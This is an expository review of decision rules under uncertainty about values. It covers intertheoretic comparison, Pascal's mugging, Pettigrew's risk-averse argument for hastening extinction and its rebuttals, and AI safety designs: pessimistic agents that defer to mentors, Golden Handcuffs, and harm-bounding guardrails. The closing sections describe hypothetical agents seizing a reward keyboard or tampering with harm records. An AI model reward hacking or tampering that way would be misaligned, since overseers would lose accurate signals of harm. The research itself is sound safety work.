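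They test this on utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, for example by adding up the square root of each person's wellbeing. Suppose wellbeing is measured in years lived, and a drug gives each of two people nine more years. If the two are the same age, saving both is twice as good as saving one on either theory. If both are 16, saving the second person adds 25 − 16 = 9 utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If both are 64, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones. The theories' agreement that saving both is twice as good therefore doesn't fix a single exchange rate between their units.

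The choice of reference case can also determine which theory outweighs the other. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by total welfare, and average utilitarianism ranks them by average welfare. If the designer equates their units in a world with one inhabitant, then giving one more unit of welfare to each of ten billion people counts for ten billion under the total view and one under the average view. The total view therefore outweighs the average view on almost every question about population. The reverse happens if the designer equates the units in a world of 10^100 people.

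### Giving each hypothesis an equal say

MacAskill and colleagues think that some theories can be compared directly, because a theory is more than its ranking of options. For theories that can't, they want a rule that gives equally likely theories equal influence.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good under every theory, and the worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object with the case of Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism under which the best possible option is saving ten billion lives and the worst is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. She gives 1% to an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Applying Lockhart's rule to all possible options makes lying as bad under absolutism as forcing ten billion people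 to live in agony is under utilitarianism. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if she gives absolutism a probability of only 0.000001%.

Their own rule instead equalizes the variance by dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation across the options. A theory that gives every option the same value has no influence on a decision, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from doing so. Absolutism puts its options at two extremes, so its standard deviation is large relative to its range, and dividing by it shrinks the gap between telling the truth and lying.

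Under this rule, the size of "-ALOT" has no effect. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, a fraction f of all plans is disastrous and the others are equally good. After the division, a disastrous plan is 1/√(f(1 − f)) standard deviations worse than the others, whether the designer gave it a value of −30 or −1,000,000. If one plan in 100 is disastrous, the gap is about 10. An agent that assigns this hypothesis a probability of 1% will still choose a disastrous plan if that plan is better by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation under the 99% hypothesis. If one plan in a million is disastrous, the gap is about 1,000, and the agent will choose the plan only if it is better by more than about ten standard deviations under the 99% hypothesis.

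MacAskill and colleagues accept that the rule ignores absolute stakes. They use it only for theories that can't be compared, where there is no fact about which theory has more at stake. But a designer who builds in a bad tail usually believes the disaster would be far worse than the ordinary gains would be good, and equalizing the variance would remove that difference.

The result also depends on how one counts the options. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, one theory scores four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another scores them at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets of scores have a variance of 54. Counting the last option as two nearly identical ones raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. The second theory's rises more, so that theory loses influence. Assigning each option a size, and dividing that size when an option splits, prevents this. For an AI with countless possible plans, the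 designer would have to choose those sizes.

The designer must also decide whether to equalize the variance within each decision or across all the decisions the agent might face. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the first, partly because nobody can survey every conceivable option. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer the second, because the first can give an agent cyclical preferences. When a decision has only two options, rescaling within it makes the gap between them the same under every hypothesis, so the choice becomes a vote weighted by probability. Suppose three equally likely hypotheses rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Offered two plans at a time, the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, by two votes to one each time.

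Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods that avoid comparing theories, including this one, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than an alternative under every theory the person takes seriously. Suppose an agent has three equally likely hypotheses and faces three yes-or-no decisions. Refusing is always worth 0. Acting is worth 1 under two of the hypotheses and −10 under the third, and the losing hypothesis is different each time. If the agent follows the majority of hypotheses, it acts all three times. Its total is then 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 under every hypothesis, so it would have done better to refuse every time.

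Another approach treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. In the "moral parliament" suggested by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Economists have formal rules for such bargaining. The Nash solution starts from a disagreement point, the outcome if there is no deal, and picks the outcome with the highest product of everyone's gains over that point. Multiplying one party's values by 1,000 multiplies every product by the same factor, so the units don't affect which outcome is chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

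The LessWrong post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every method of this kind is vulnerable to lying and affected by irrelevant alternatives, unless one party dictates the result. Lying is a minor concern here because, as MacAskill and colleagues observe about voting, theories aren't agents and can't hide their rankings. The disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal, matters more because bargaining excludes any outcome that leaves a party worse off than that. If the disagreement point is that the AI does nothing, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion can rule out every action that is worse than nothing under that hypothesis.

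### Where zero lies

An agent that maximizes the average needs a common unit but no common zero, while a worst-case planner needs both. Plan B with a bad value of −30 shows how moving the zero changes the planner's choice:

| How the designer writes the values | Plan A under the two hypotheses | Plan B under the two hypotheses | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 5 and 5 | 10 and −30 | A |
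| Adding 50 under the second hypothesis | 5 and 55 | 10 and 20 | B |
| Setting plan A to zero | 0 and 0 | 5 and −35 | A |
| Setting plan B to zero | −5 and 35 | 0 and 0 | B |

In every row, plan B is better by 5 under the first hypothesis and worse by 35 under the second. The last two rows illustrate a point Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make about robots that use inverse reward design. Subtracting one action's features from those of every action gives that action a score of zero under every candidate reward. The worst-case planner then picks that action unless an alternative is better under all the rewards. A feature's zero point is usually arbitrary, so the robot's caution would be arbitrary too.

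They concluded that each reward has to be measured relative to something, and they tried three reference points in Lavaland:

- **The initial state.** Staying where it started scores zero under every reward, so the robot tends to stay there when the rewards disagree strongly.
- **Average behavior in training.** The robot's typical training path scores zero, so when in doubt it tries to repeat what it did there.
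- **The other available paths.** The robot subtracts log Σ exp(w·φ) from each path's score under the reward weights w, where the sum runs over the features φ of all possible paths. This is close to the score of the best path when that path is far ahead of the others.

With the third reference point, the planner roughly minimizes its greatest possible regret. Plan A could be up to 5 worse than the best available plan and plan B up to 35 worse, so the planner picks plan A. The choice still depends on the unit. If the designer multiplies all the values under the first hypothesis by ten, plan A's possible regret becomes 50 and the planner switches to plan B.

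Training behavior worked best as the reference point in the experiments, probably because the test maps usually had a familiar kind of path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

### Values without a limit

Even with a common unit and zero, a hypothesis may have no lowest value. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use some unheard-of power to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. Suppose you give the threat a probability of one in 10^20, and the stranger mentions 10^30 victims. The expected number of victims is then ten billion, so you hand over the wallet. If you find the threat less believable, the stranger can name a larger number. An outlandish value hypothesis could have the same effect on an AI without any stranger.

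*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows how hard it is to dismiss such cases. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then to swap that for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and reduces the probability of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a chance of less than one in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 more years, and soon dies.

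If each ticket is better than the one before and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. A theory that accepts this is reckless, in Beckstead and Thomas's terms, because it ranks a tiny chance of a vast benefit above a sure but smaller one. A theory is timid if, at some point, no increase in the reward justifies even a slightly lower chance of getting it. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must deny that "better than" is transitive.

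The choice between recklessness and timidity also arises for bad outcomes. A reckless agent prefers 1,000 years of suffering for certain to a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer period. For agents that maximize expected value, recklessness here means values have no lower limit, and timidity means they have one.

Infinite values make the problem worse. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, under which lying is worth 9.99, and gives 1% to an absolutist theory under which lying is infinitely wrong. The average value of lying is then minus infinity. But Doug should also give some probability to a theory under which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, and some to theories under which each option is infinitely right. The average value of every option is then undefined, so Doug can't compare them.

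MacAskill and colleagues reject the reply that such theories deserve a probability of exactly zero, because nobody could then find evidence for them. They suggest either treating absolutist theories as rankings only, or equating the two theories on the wrongness of lying instead of the value of a life. Under the second approach, saving a life would be infinitely more important for the utilitarian than for the absolutist. Doug should then lie if he gives this version of utilitarianism even about a hundredth of the probability he gives to absolutism. They add that infinite stakes also cause problems when the uncertainty is about ordinary facts, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution there either.

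An average can be undefined even if every possible value is finite. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) uses the Pasadena game as an example. The game's payoff is (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n with probability 1/2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which sums to about 0.69. But the game doesn't set an order for its outcomes, and the sum depends on the order. Repeatedly adding one positive term and then two negative ones gives about 0.35, and other orders can give any total.

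Wilkinson argues that the expected value of the real future may be undefined. Suppose life spreads to clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach another, and each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The expected number of clusters then never falls, so the expected number of cluster-years over all time is infinite. If those years are equally likely to be good or bad on the whole, the average combines an infinite gain with an infinite loss. Opposite corrections canceled in Armstrong's proof, but with such heavy tails they have no defined sum.

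If this model has any positive probability, the average value of the whole future is undefined, and so is the average value of every option. The argument assumes that a life counts equally whenever it is lived and that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its lives. An AI whose objective covers only next week's deliveries would not have the problem. Wilkinson describes a stronger version of expected value theory that can still compare the options under both assumptions. Suitable risk-sensitive rules may also avoid the problem, but Wilkinson does not endorse that solution.

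### Limits on value and on probability

The simplest protection against extreme values is a lower limit on how bad an outcome can be. With a limit of −1000, a threat with a probability of one in 10^20 has almost no effect. The limit also determines which risks the agent ignores. At −1000, the agent accepts plan B whenever the chance of disaster is below about half a percent. The next section describes the Golden Handcuffs agent, whose designer makes a similar choice by setting a penalty called L.

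A limit makes the agent timid about the worst outcomes. Suppose that a million deaths have a value of −999 and a billion deaths have a value of −999.999. The agent would rather take a 99.8% chance of a billion deaths, which averages −998, than accept a million deaths for certain. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against this kind of timidity. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, the agent's choices may also depend on distant events it can't affect, because those events affect how close the total is to the limit.

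Limiting the values doesn't remove the problem of scale either. If every hypothesis has the same minimum and maximum value, the designer has adopted Lockhart's rule, and Sophie again can't lie to the murderer. If the designer limits most hypotheses but leaves one unlimited, that one can determine the agent's choices. Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent that uses expected utility to handle uncertainty about values must be reckless if it gives any nonzero probability to a reckless theory.

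A designer could have the agent treat very small probabilities as zero instead of limiting the values. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent ignores the mugger. But if each of its actions carries a one-in-ten-million risk of disaster, it ignores that risk too, and after ten million actions the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Its behavior also depends on how someone describes the risks. A disaster with a probability of one in 100,000 counts in full, but if an engineer lists it as 100 separate kinds of accident, each with a probability of one in ten million, the agent ignores them all.

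The threshold also does not help with hypotheses that are unlikely but not absurd. A hypothesis with a probability of 1% and a value of minus one trillion still contributes minus ten billion to the average.

### When doing nothing is also dangerous

Plan A has so far been worth 5 for certain. Suppose plan A means leaving the world as it is, and the agent assigns a 1% probability to a hypothesis under which the present world contains terrible suffering that people have overlooked. If that would make plan A worth −1000, its average is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −5.05. Plan B with a bad value of −30 still averages 6, so the agent now picks plan B. The worst-case rule makes the same choice, because −30 is better than −1000. Caution about values can therefore push an agent into drastic action if the worst possibilities are worse for inaction than for action.

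If every option could be worth −1000, the worst-case rule ranks them all equally. In practice, the agent would choose an option estimated at −999.9 over one estimated at −1000, even if the difference were only noise. Using the initial state as a reference point hides this problem by giving inaction a value of zero under every hypothesis. That value would be wrong for a robot that has stopped halfway across a railway crossing, where doing nothing is dangerous.

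An agent can be paralyzed in a more literal sense if it acts only when every acceptable way of assigning numbers to its values favors the same option. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view under which one person's wellbeing can't be compared with another's. The person can save 100 lives or cure a stranger's headache. Utilitarianism values these at 1,000,000 and 1. The other view doesn't rank them, so any pair of numbers is acceptable, including 1 for the lives and a trillion for the headache. Weighted at 0.01%, that trillion adds 100 million to the headache's average value, while the lives average only about 1 million. Other pairs favor saving the lives, so the person gets no recommendation.

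Equalizing the variance solves this case because it prevents anyone from assigning the other view such enormous differences in value between options. Even the least favorable numbers then have about the same spread as the utilitarian ones, so the choice follows the 99.99% credence in utilitarianism. The rule that erases a designer's belief about how bad a disaster would be also prevents a very improbable view from blocking every decision.

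### The argument for extinction

Inaction is most dangerous when humanity's long-run future is at stake. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that a moderately risk-averse person who counts all human happiness and suffering equally should prefer to bring human extinction closer. Pettigrew remains agnostic about this conclusion, but many readers will see the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the premises.

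The argument uses four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, and the long futures contain ten billion people at any time for a billion years. The rule for combining the values is Buchak's risk-weighted utility with w(p) = p^1.5. Someone with this attitude would take 36 units for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing. Pettigrew's figures lead to the weights in the last column:

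| Future | Value | Probability | Weight after risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 67 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but with risk aversion it gets only about a fifth as much weight.

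A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. The Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units, but it lowers risk-weighted utility by about 9 million because it makes the miserable future slightly more likely. The Quiet End Foundation raises risk-weighted utility by about 9 million. With these figures, the ranking reverses when the exponent in w rises above about 1.41.

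Other cautious rules lead to similar choices. If certain extinction, worth 10^4, were an option, a donor following the worst-case rule would choose it over any future that might be miserable. A donor following the tail-average rule would also choose it over leaving things as they are, unless the tail covered more than about 99.999% of cases.

Pettigrew checks whether changes to the figures would reverse the ranking. Art, science and other achievements might add value beyond happiness, but at an exponent of 1.5 they would have to make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable to reverse it. Raising the initial probability of extinction to one in six doesn't reverse it either. Pettigrew finds the ranking less stable if both charities also spend some of their money on improving the future if humanity survives. The Happy Future Fund then soon ranks higher at an exponent of 1.5, though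 more risk-averse donors still prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

A further argument extends the conclusion to people who aren't risk-averse. Pettigrew imagines a hiker leading a roped group who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous climb when some of the group would refuse the risk. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that a choice should give extra weight to the more cautious people it affects. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the case better. They add that present choices affect who will exist and how those people will feel about risk, so there may be no fixed set of attitudes to respect. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, likewise argues that no known way of combining people's attitudes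 works when the population depends on the choice.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's other replies apply even to a risk-averse person, who could work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. For the same reduction in the probability of that future, making a better future more likely is preferable to making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. In Pettigrew's figures, the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion, so direct work would not have to lower it by much to do better.

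They also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction peacefully. Realistic methods, such as war or runaway climate change, might leave survivors in a worse world. With Pettigrew's figures, raising the probability of the miserable future by less than one in a trillion would cancel the Quiet End Foundation's whole advantage.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a further oddity in the risk-weighted rule. In their example, humanity lives on one of two inhabited planets. Both planets will become utopias, worth 100 each, with probability 70%, or dystopias, worth −100 each, with probability 30%. With w(p) = p², the rule favors extinction on both planets, which scores 0, over letting both continue, which scores −4. Humanity can end only itself now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it end both civilizations. Ending itself now scores −2 and waiting scores −31, so the rule favors ending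 humanity now, even though this gives up the chance to prevent the other planet's gamble, which the rule also rates as worse than extinction. Waiting scores so low because, compared with letting both planets continue, it adds a middle outcome that takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

The commenter's imagined AI could reach Pettigrew's conclusion without being risk-averse. If every inhabited world has plan B's values, including a 10% chance of −1000, each averages −91, and the AI would prefer an empty world that is certainly worth 0. But if the designer gives the empty world a 10% chance of being worth −1000 and a 90% chance of being worth 0, it averages −100, and the AI chooses an inhabited one.

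## Agents that yield control when disaster becomes plausible

When every inhabited world might be terrible, an AI that has to choose for itself may end up preferring an empty one. If it has a mentor, it can let the mentor choose instead. Researchers have designed idealized agents that do this when they can't rule out disaster, and have proved theorems about how well and how safely those agents act.

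*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called Heaven or Hell to explain why an agent may need a mentor. One of the agent's two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Trying either action could trap it in low rewards, but ignoring either could mean missing the high ones. A mentor who knows which action is better can solve the problem with one demonstration. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake.

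The agents in this section are reinforcement learners, so their uncertainty about value is uncertainty about future rewards. Each of their hypotheses is a world-model, which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history of actions. One world-model might predict high rewards after plan B, while another predicts terrible ones.

### A worst case over the likeliest world-models

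The agent that Cohen and Hutter designed in 2020 starts with a probability for every world-model on a list, which may be infinite, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it plans as follows:

1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability.
2. It keeps models from the top of the ranking until their total probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95.
3. It scores each policy by the lowest value that the policy has under any model it kept, and follows the policy with the highest score.

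The value of a policy is a weighted average of its expected rewards,

V = (1 − γ) × E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so V does too.

Suppose on this scale plan A is worth 0.5. Plan B is worth 0.9 under a model with a probability of 90% and 0 under a model with a probability of 10%. Its mean is 0.81, so an agent that averages over the models would choose it. With β = 0.85, the pessimistic agent keeps only the more likely model and also chooses plan B. With β = 0.95, it keeps both models, so plan B's worst-case value is 0 and the agent chooses plan A. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule with a procedure for choosing the set of distributions.

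The agent also assigns probabilities to the policies its mentor might follow. At each step, it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates the value X of that policy in that world-model. It defers to the mentor if X exceeds its own pessimistic score Y by more than a random positive amount Z. If Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, an agent with X = 0.8 and Y = 0.5 defers with probability 15%. If Y rises to 0.75, the probability falls to 2.5%.

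The agent always defers when Y is 0, that is, when no policy has a positive value under every model it kept. Designers can make this rare by keeping all actual rewards above some small positive number.

### Doing as well as the mentor

Cohen and Hutter assume realizability for both the environment and the mentor's policy. They then prove two results that hold with probability 1 as the number of steps t grows:

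lim inf [V(agent) − V(mentor)] ≥ 0

P(the agent defers at step t) → 0

In the long run, the agent's policy therefore performs at least as well as the mentor's, and the agent almost stops asking for help.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. An agent that can choose either side will, in the long run, choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. An observer could eventually tell the two apart, so β doesn't measure how closely the agent imitates its mentor. Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to outperform people too. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to use any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real given its observations, and they think people often miss such patterns.

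These results set no deadline by which the agent must catch up. Plaut and colleagues also object that this kind of result measures success by comparing the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. An agent that chose Hell counts as a success, because the mentor couldn't do any better from there.

Plaut and colleagues instead measure regret from the start. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned minus the total the agent earned. Their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any in which the mentor has already shown it what to do. They assume that what is right in one situation is usually nearly right in similar ones, but less reliably as the situations become less similar. Under this and some standard assumptions, they prove that regret and the number of requests both grow more slowly than time, so the average of each per step goes to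 zero.

The guarantee weakens as situations take more numbers to describe. If it takes n numbers, the bound on total regret after T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on regret per step takes 16 times as many steps when n = 1, and about four million times as many when n = 10.

### Never being the first to cause a disaster

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any such event, for example a particular kind of catastrophe. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes E unless E has already happened:

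P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the probability that the agent initially assigns to the true environment μ, and c is a positive constant that depends on E. The bound approaches certainty as β approaches 1. If the mentor would never cause E, E probably never happens.

The proof uses an imaginary environment that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which every reward is 0.

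1. As long as E has not happened, the two predict exactly the same observations and rewards. No evidence can favor one over the other, so the twin's probability stays at c times that of the true environment.
2. If the twin's probability is greater than 1 − β, the agent must include it among the models it keeps, because the models it leaves out have a total probability below 1 − β.
3. Under the twin, any policy that immediately causes E is worth 0. The agent therefore chooses another policy or, if every policy scores 0, defers to the mentor.
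4. The true environment's probability can fall through misleading evidence. But the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its initial value is at most 1/k, and this gives the bound.

The designers don't have to define E, or even think of it. They only need the agent's world-models to include the twin, which they can ensure by including every model below some limit on computing time and memory. The theorem then covers any event that a program could recognize within a related limit. This includes events that people wouldn't recognize immediately, such as the agent doing something that will probably kill everyone next year, but recognizing that event may take far more computation than recognizing the deaths themselves.

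For complicated events, β has to be extremely close to 1. Suppose each additional bit in a world-model's description halves its initial probability, and describing E adds 20 bits. Then c is about one in a million. If the mentor takes every action for a while, w(μ) could rise to one half, but c would stay the same. To be 99% sure that the agent is never the first to cause E, the designers would then need a β of about 0.999999995.

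The theorem also implies that, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided such actions are easy enough to recognize. The agent also loses the usual reason for taking a drastic step toward a goal. Under the twin, nothing after the first occurrence of E has any value, so the agent can't gain by causing E.

Cohen and Hutter give an informal argument that pessimism could also discourage reward hacking. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards into a computer. In one world-model, the reward is whatever someone types, while in another it is how satisfied the operator is, and both fit all the evidence so far. An agent that averages over the models might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would score this plan no higher than its value under the second, which is presumably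 low because the operator would object. They add that people should take the danger more seriously than this reassurance until someone makes the argument rigorous.

### Golden handcuffs

In 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed an agent called Golden Handcuffs that maximizes ordinary expected value. Its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designer includes world-models in which rewards can be as low as −L, for some large L. The agent therefore believes it could lose more than it could gain. A separate rule hands control to a mentor whenever the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or below.

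Let p be the probability that every reward from now on will be −L. If that happens, the agent's value is −L. If it doesn't, the value is at most 1. So

V ≤ (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

The right-hand side is −1 or less when (L + 1)p is at least 2. The mentor therefore always takes over once

p ≥ 2 / (L + 1)

With L = 1000, the agent yields at a probability of about 1 in 500, and with L = 1,000,000 at about 1 in 500,000. If it expects only moderate rewards otherwise, it yields at a smaller probability. For example, with L = 1000 and an expected value of 0.5 otherwise, it yields at about 1 in 667.

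| Probability that every future reward is −L | Highest possible value, L = 1000 | Highest possible value, L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | −9 (mentor takes over) |
| 1 in 100 | −9 (mentor takes over) | −9,999 (mentor takes over) |

The agent doesn't remain this fearful about everything. Each ordinary reward is evidence against the world-models that predicted −L at that point, so familiar activities soon look safe. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the rule calls the mentor is at most

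L / (1 − γ) × ln(1 / w(μ))

This number is finite but can be large. With γ = 0.9, L = 1,000 and a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, it is about 7 million steps. With L = 1,000,000, it is about 7 billion.

Since the agent avoids new things, it learns about them from its mentors. At step t, there is a t^(−1/3) probability that it lets a randomly chosen mentor act for a while. This probability is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. With γ = 0.9, these periods take up at most about 35% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion.

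Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this is enough for the agent to catch up with its best mentor. At each step, they measure how much more value the best mentor would get than the agent from that point on. Over T steps, the expected sum of the squared gaps grows no faster than T^(2/3) × log T, so the average gap goes to zero. As in the pessimistic agent's result, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it doesn't count value already lost to irreversible mistakes.

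### Novelty as a short stopping program

The safety proof for Golden Handcuffs needs a definition of novelty that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. A moment counts as novel if a short program that reads the agent's history from the beginning halts exactly then. "Halt the first time the whole power grid goes down" is a short program, so that moment is novel. An ordinary moment usually needs a longer program, because only its date distinguishes it, and later dates usually take more bits to write.

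For every such stopping program, there is a world-model in which the world behaves normally until the program halts, and then every reward is −L. Until then, the agent's experience can't count against this model. Because the agent's prior favors short programs, the −L future has a probability of at least a constant times 2^(−k) when the stopping program is k bits long. If L is large enough, that probability exceeds 2/(L + 1), and the mentor takes over.

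Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether an event E has just happened. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. A larger L also keeps the agent from causing E for a while after that. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, for example, a mentor must be in control for each of the first 36 occurrences.

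The penalty has to grow very fast as events become more complicated. Even if C were zero, L = 1,000,000 would cover only events that a program of fewer than 20 bits can recognize, and 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. An event that takes 100 bits would need an L of about 10^30. The bound on how often the mentor takes over would grow in proportion to L, although the actual number of takeovers could be much lower.

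This definition of novelty also covers events that aren't dangerous. For example, "halt at step one million" is a short program, so with a large enough L the agent would call its mentor at that step even if nothing unusual were happening.

### Changing the rule or changing the range of values

The pessimistic agent changes the decision rule and keeps its rewards between 0 and 1, whereas Golden Handcuffs still has the agent maximize expected value and changes only which rewards it considers possible. This second approach is close to Armstrong's advice to put any good reason for caution into the values. It also avoids the reversals over time that maxmin preferences can cause, because the agent still plans by expected utility.

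The two designs treat unlikely disasters differently. Suppose a single world-model, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, predicts that an action will ruin everything. With β = 0.99, the pessimistic agent may leave that model out and ignore the risk, but with β = 0.9999 it has to include the model and give the action the lowest possible value. The Golden Handcuffs agent weighs the risk in proportion to its probability and to L. With L = 1000, the action is worth at most about 0, so the agent will look for something better. With L = 10,000, it is worth at most −9, and if every alternative is as bad, the mentor takes over.

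An example from Wyeth and Hutter shows why the range of rewards matters even for an agent that follows a worst-case rule. A safe action pays 1 at every step. A risky action pays 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t), so always playing safe is worth 1. The value of always taking the risk depends on what the agent assumes about the missing future:

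| Assumption about the missing future | Value of always taking the risk | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is dead and gets nothing | 2/3 | Safe |
| Unknown, and the lowest possible reward is 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Unknown, and the lowest possible reward is −1000 | −666 | Safe |

In the last two rows, the agent uses the cautious Choquet average and fills the gap with the worst rewards it considers possible. If it assumes rewards can't fall below 1, the worst case isn't bad enough to make it careful. Wyeth and Hutter note that treating the gap as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

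### Upper bounds on the probability of harm

The mentor-based agents are complete designs. A designer who already has an agent could instead add a guardrail, which checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those too likely to cause harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study how such a guardrail could work when nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

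They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but no one knows which. If only that member foresees harm, averaging the committee's estimates could make a dangerous action look safe. The highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct one. But some theories are much less plausible than others, and a guardrail that blocked an action whenever any theory predicted harm would block almost everything.

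Bengio and colleagues' simplest rule multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and selects the theory with the highest product. They prove that if the observations are independent samples from a fixed source, then after some point the selected theory's estimate of the probability of harm is never below the true probability, but the theorem doesn't establish when that point comes.

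An agent's own actions usually change what it observes, so its data are rarely independent samples. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it keeps. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps only the top two, because the third theory's 8% is less than a tenth of the top three's combined 98%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all four.

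If the true theory had an initial probability w, and α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest estimate among the theories kept

for every action, at every step. As with the pessimistic agent, the proof relies on the fact that the true theory's probability is unlikely to fall far below where it started. If it doesn't, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, so the highest estimate is at least as high as the true one.

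### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds. Each machine has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the payout. The agent therefore has 1,024 hypotheses, one for each possible list. If a single payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The researchers set this limit near the best machine's average payout, so that seeking reward would conflict with safety.

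Over 10,000 games, results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail seldom intervened and the agent often died. In between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averaged over the hypotheses, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. For the theorem to apply with 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end of the range.

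The guardrail must also have a strict limit on acceptable risk. In the experiments, even with a guardrail that was given the true hypothesis, the agent often died if the limit allowed a 10% risk of death per action. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

A guardrail also needs reliable information about harm. One theory might predict actual harm, and another recorded harm. The two agree as long as the records are accurate. If the agent tampers with the records, new data will favor the second theory, under which hidden harm doesn't count. With a small enough α, the guardrail would probably still include both theories just before the agent first tampers. If the first theory treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail could block it.

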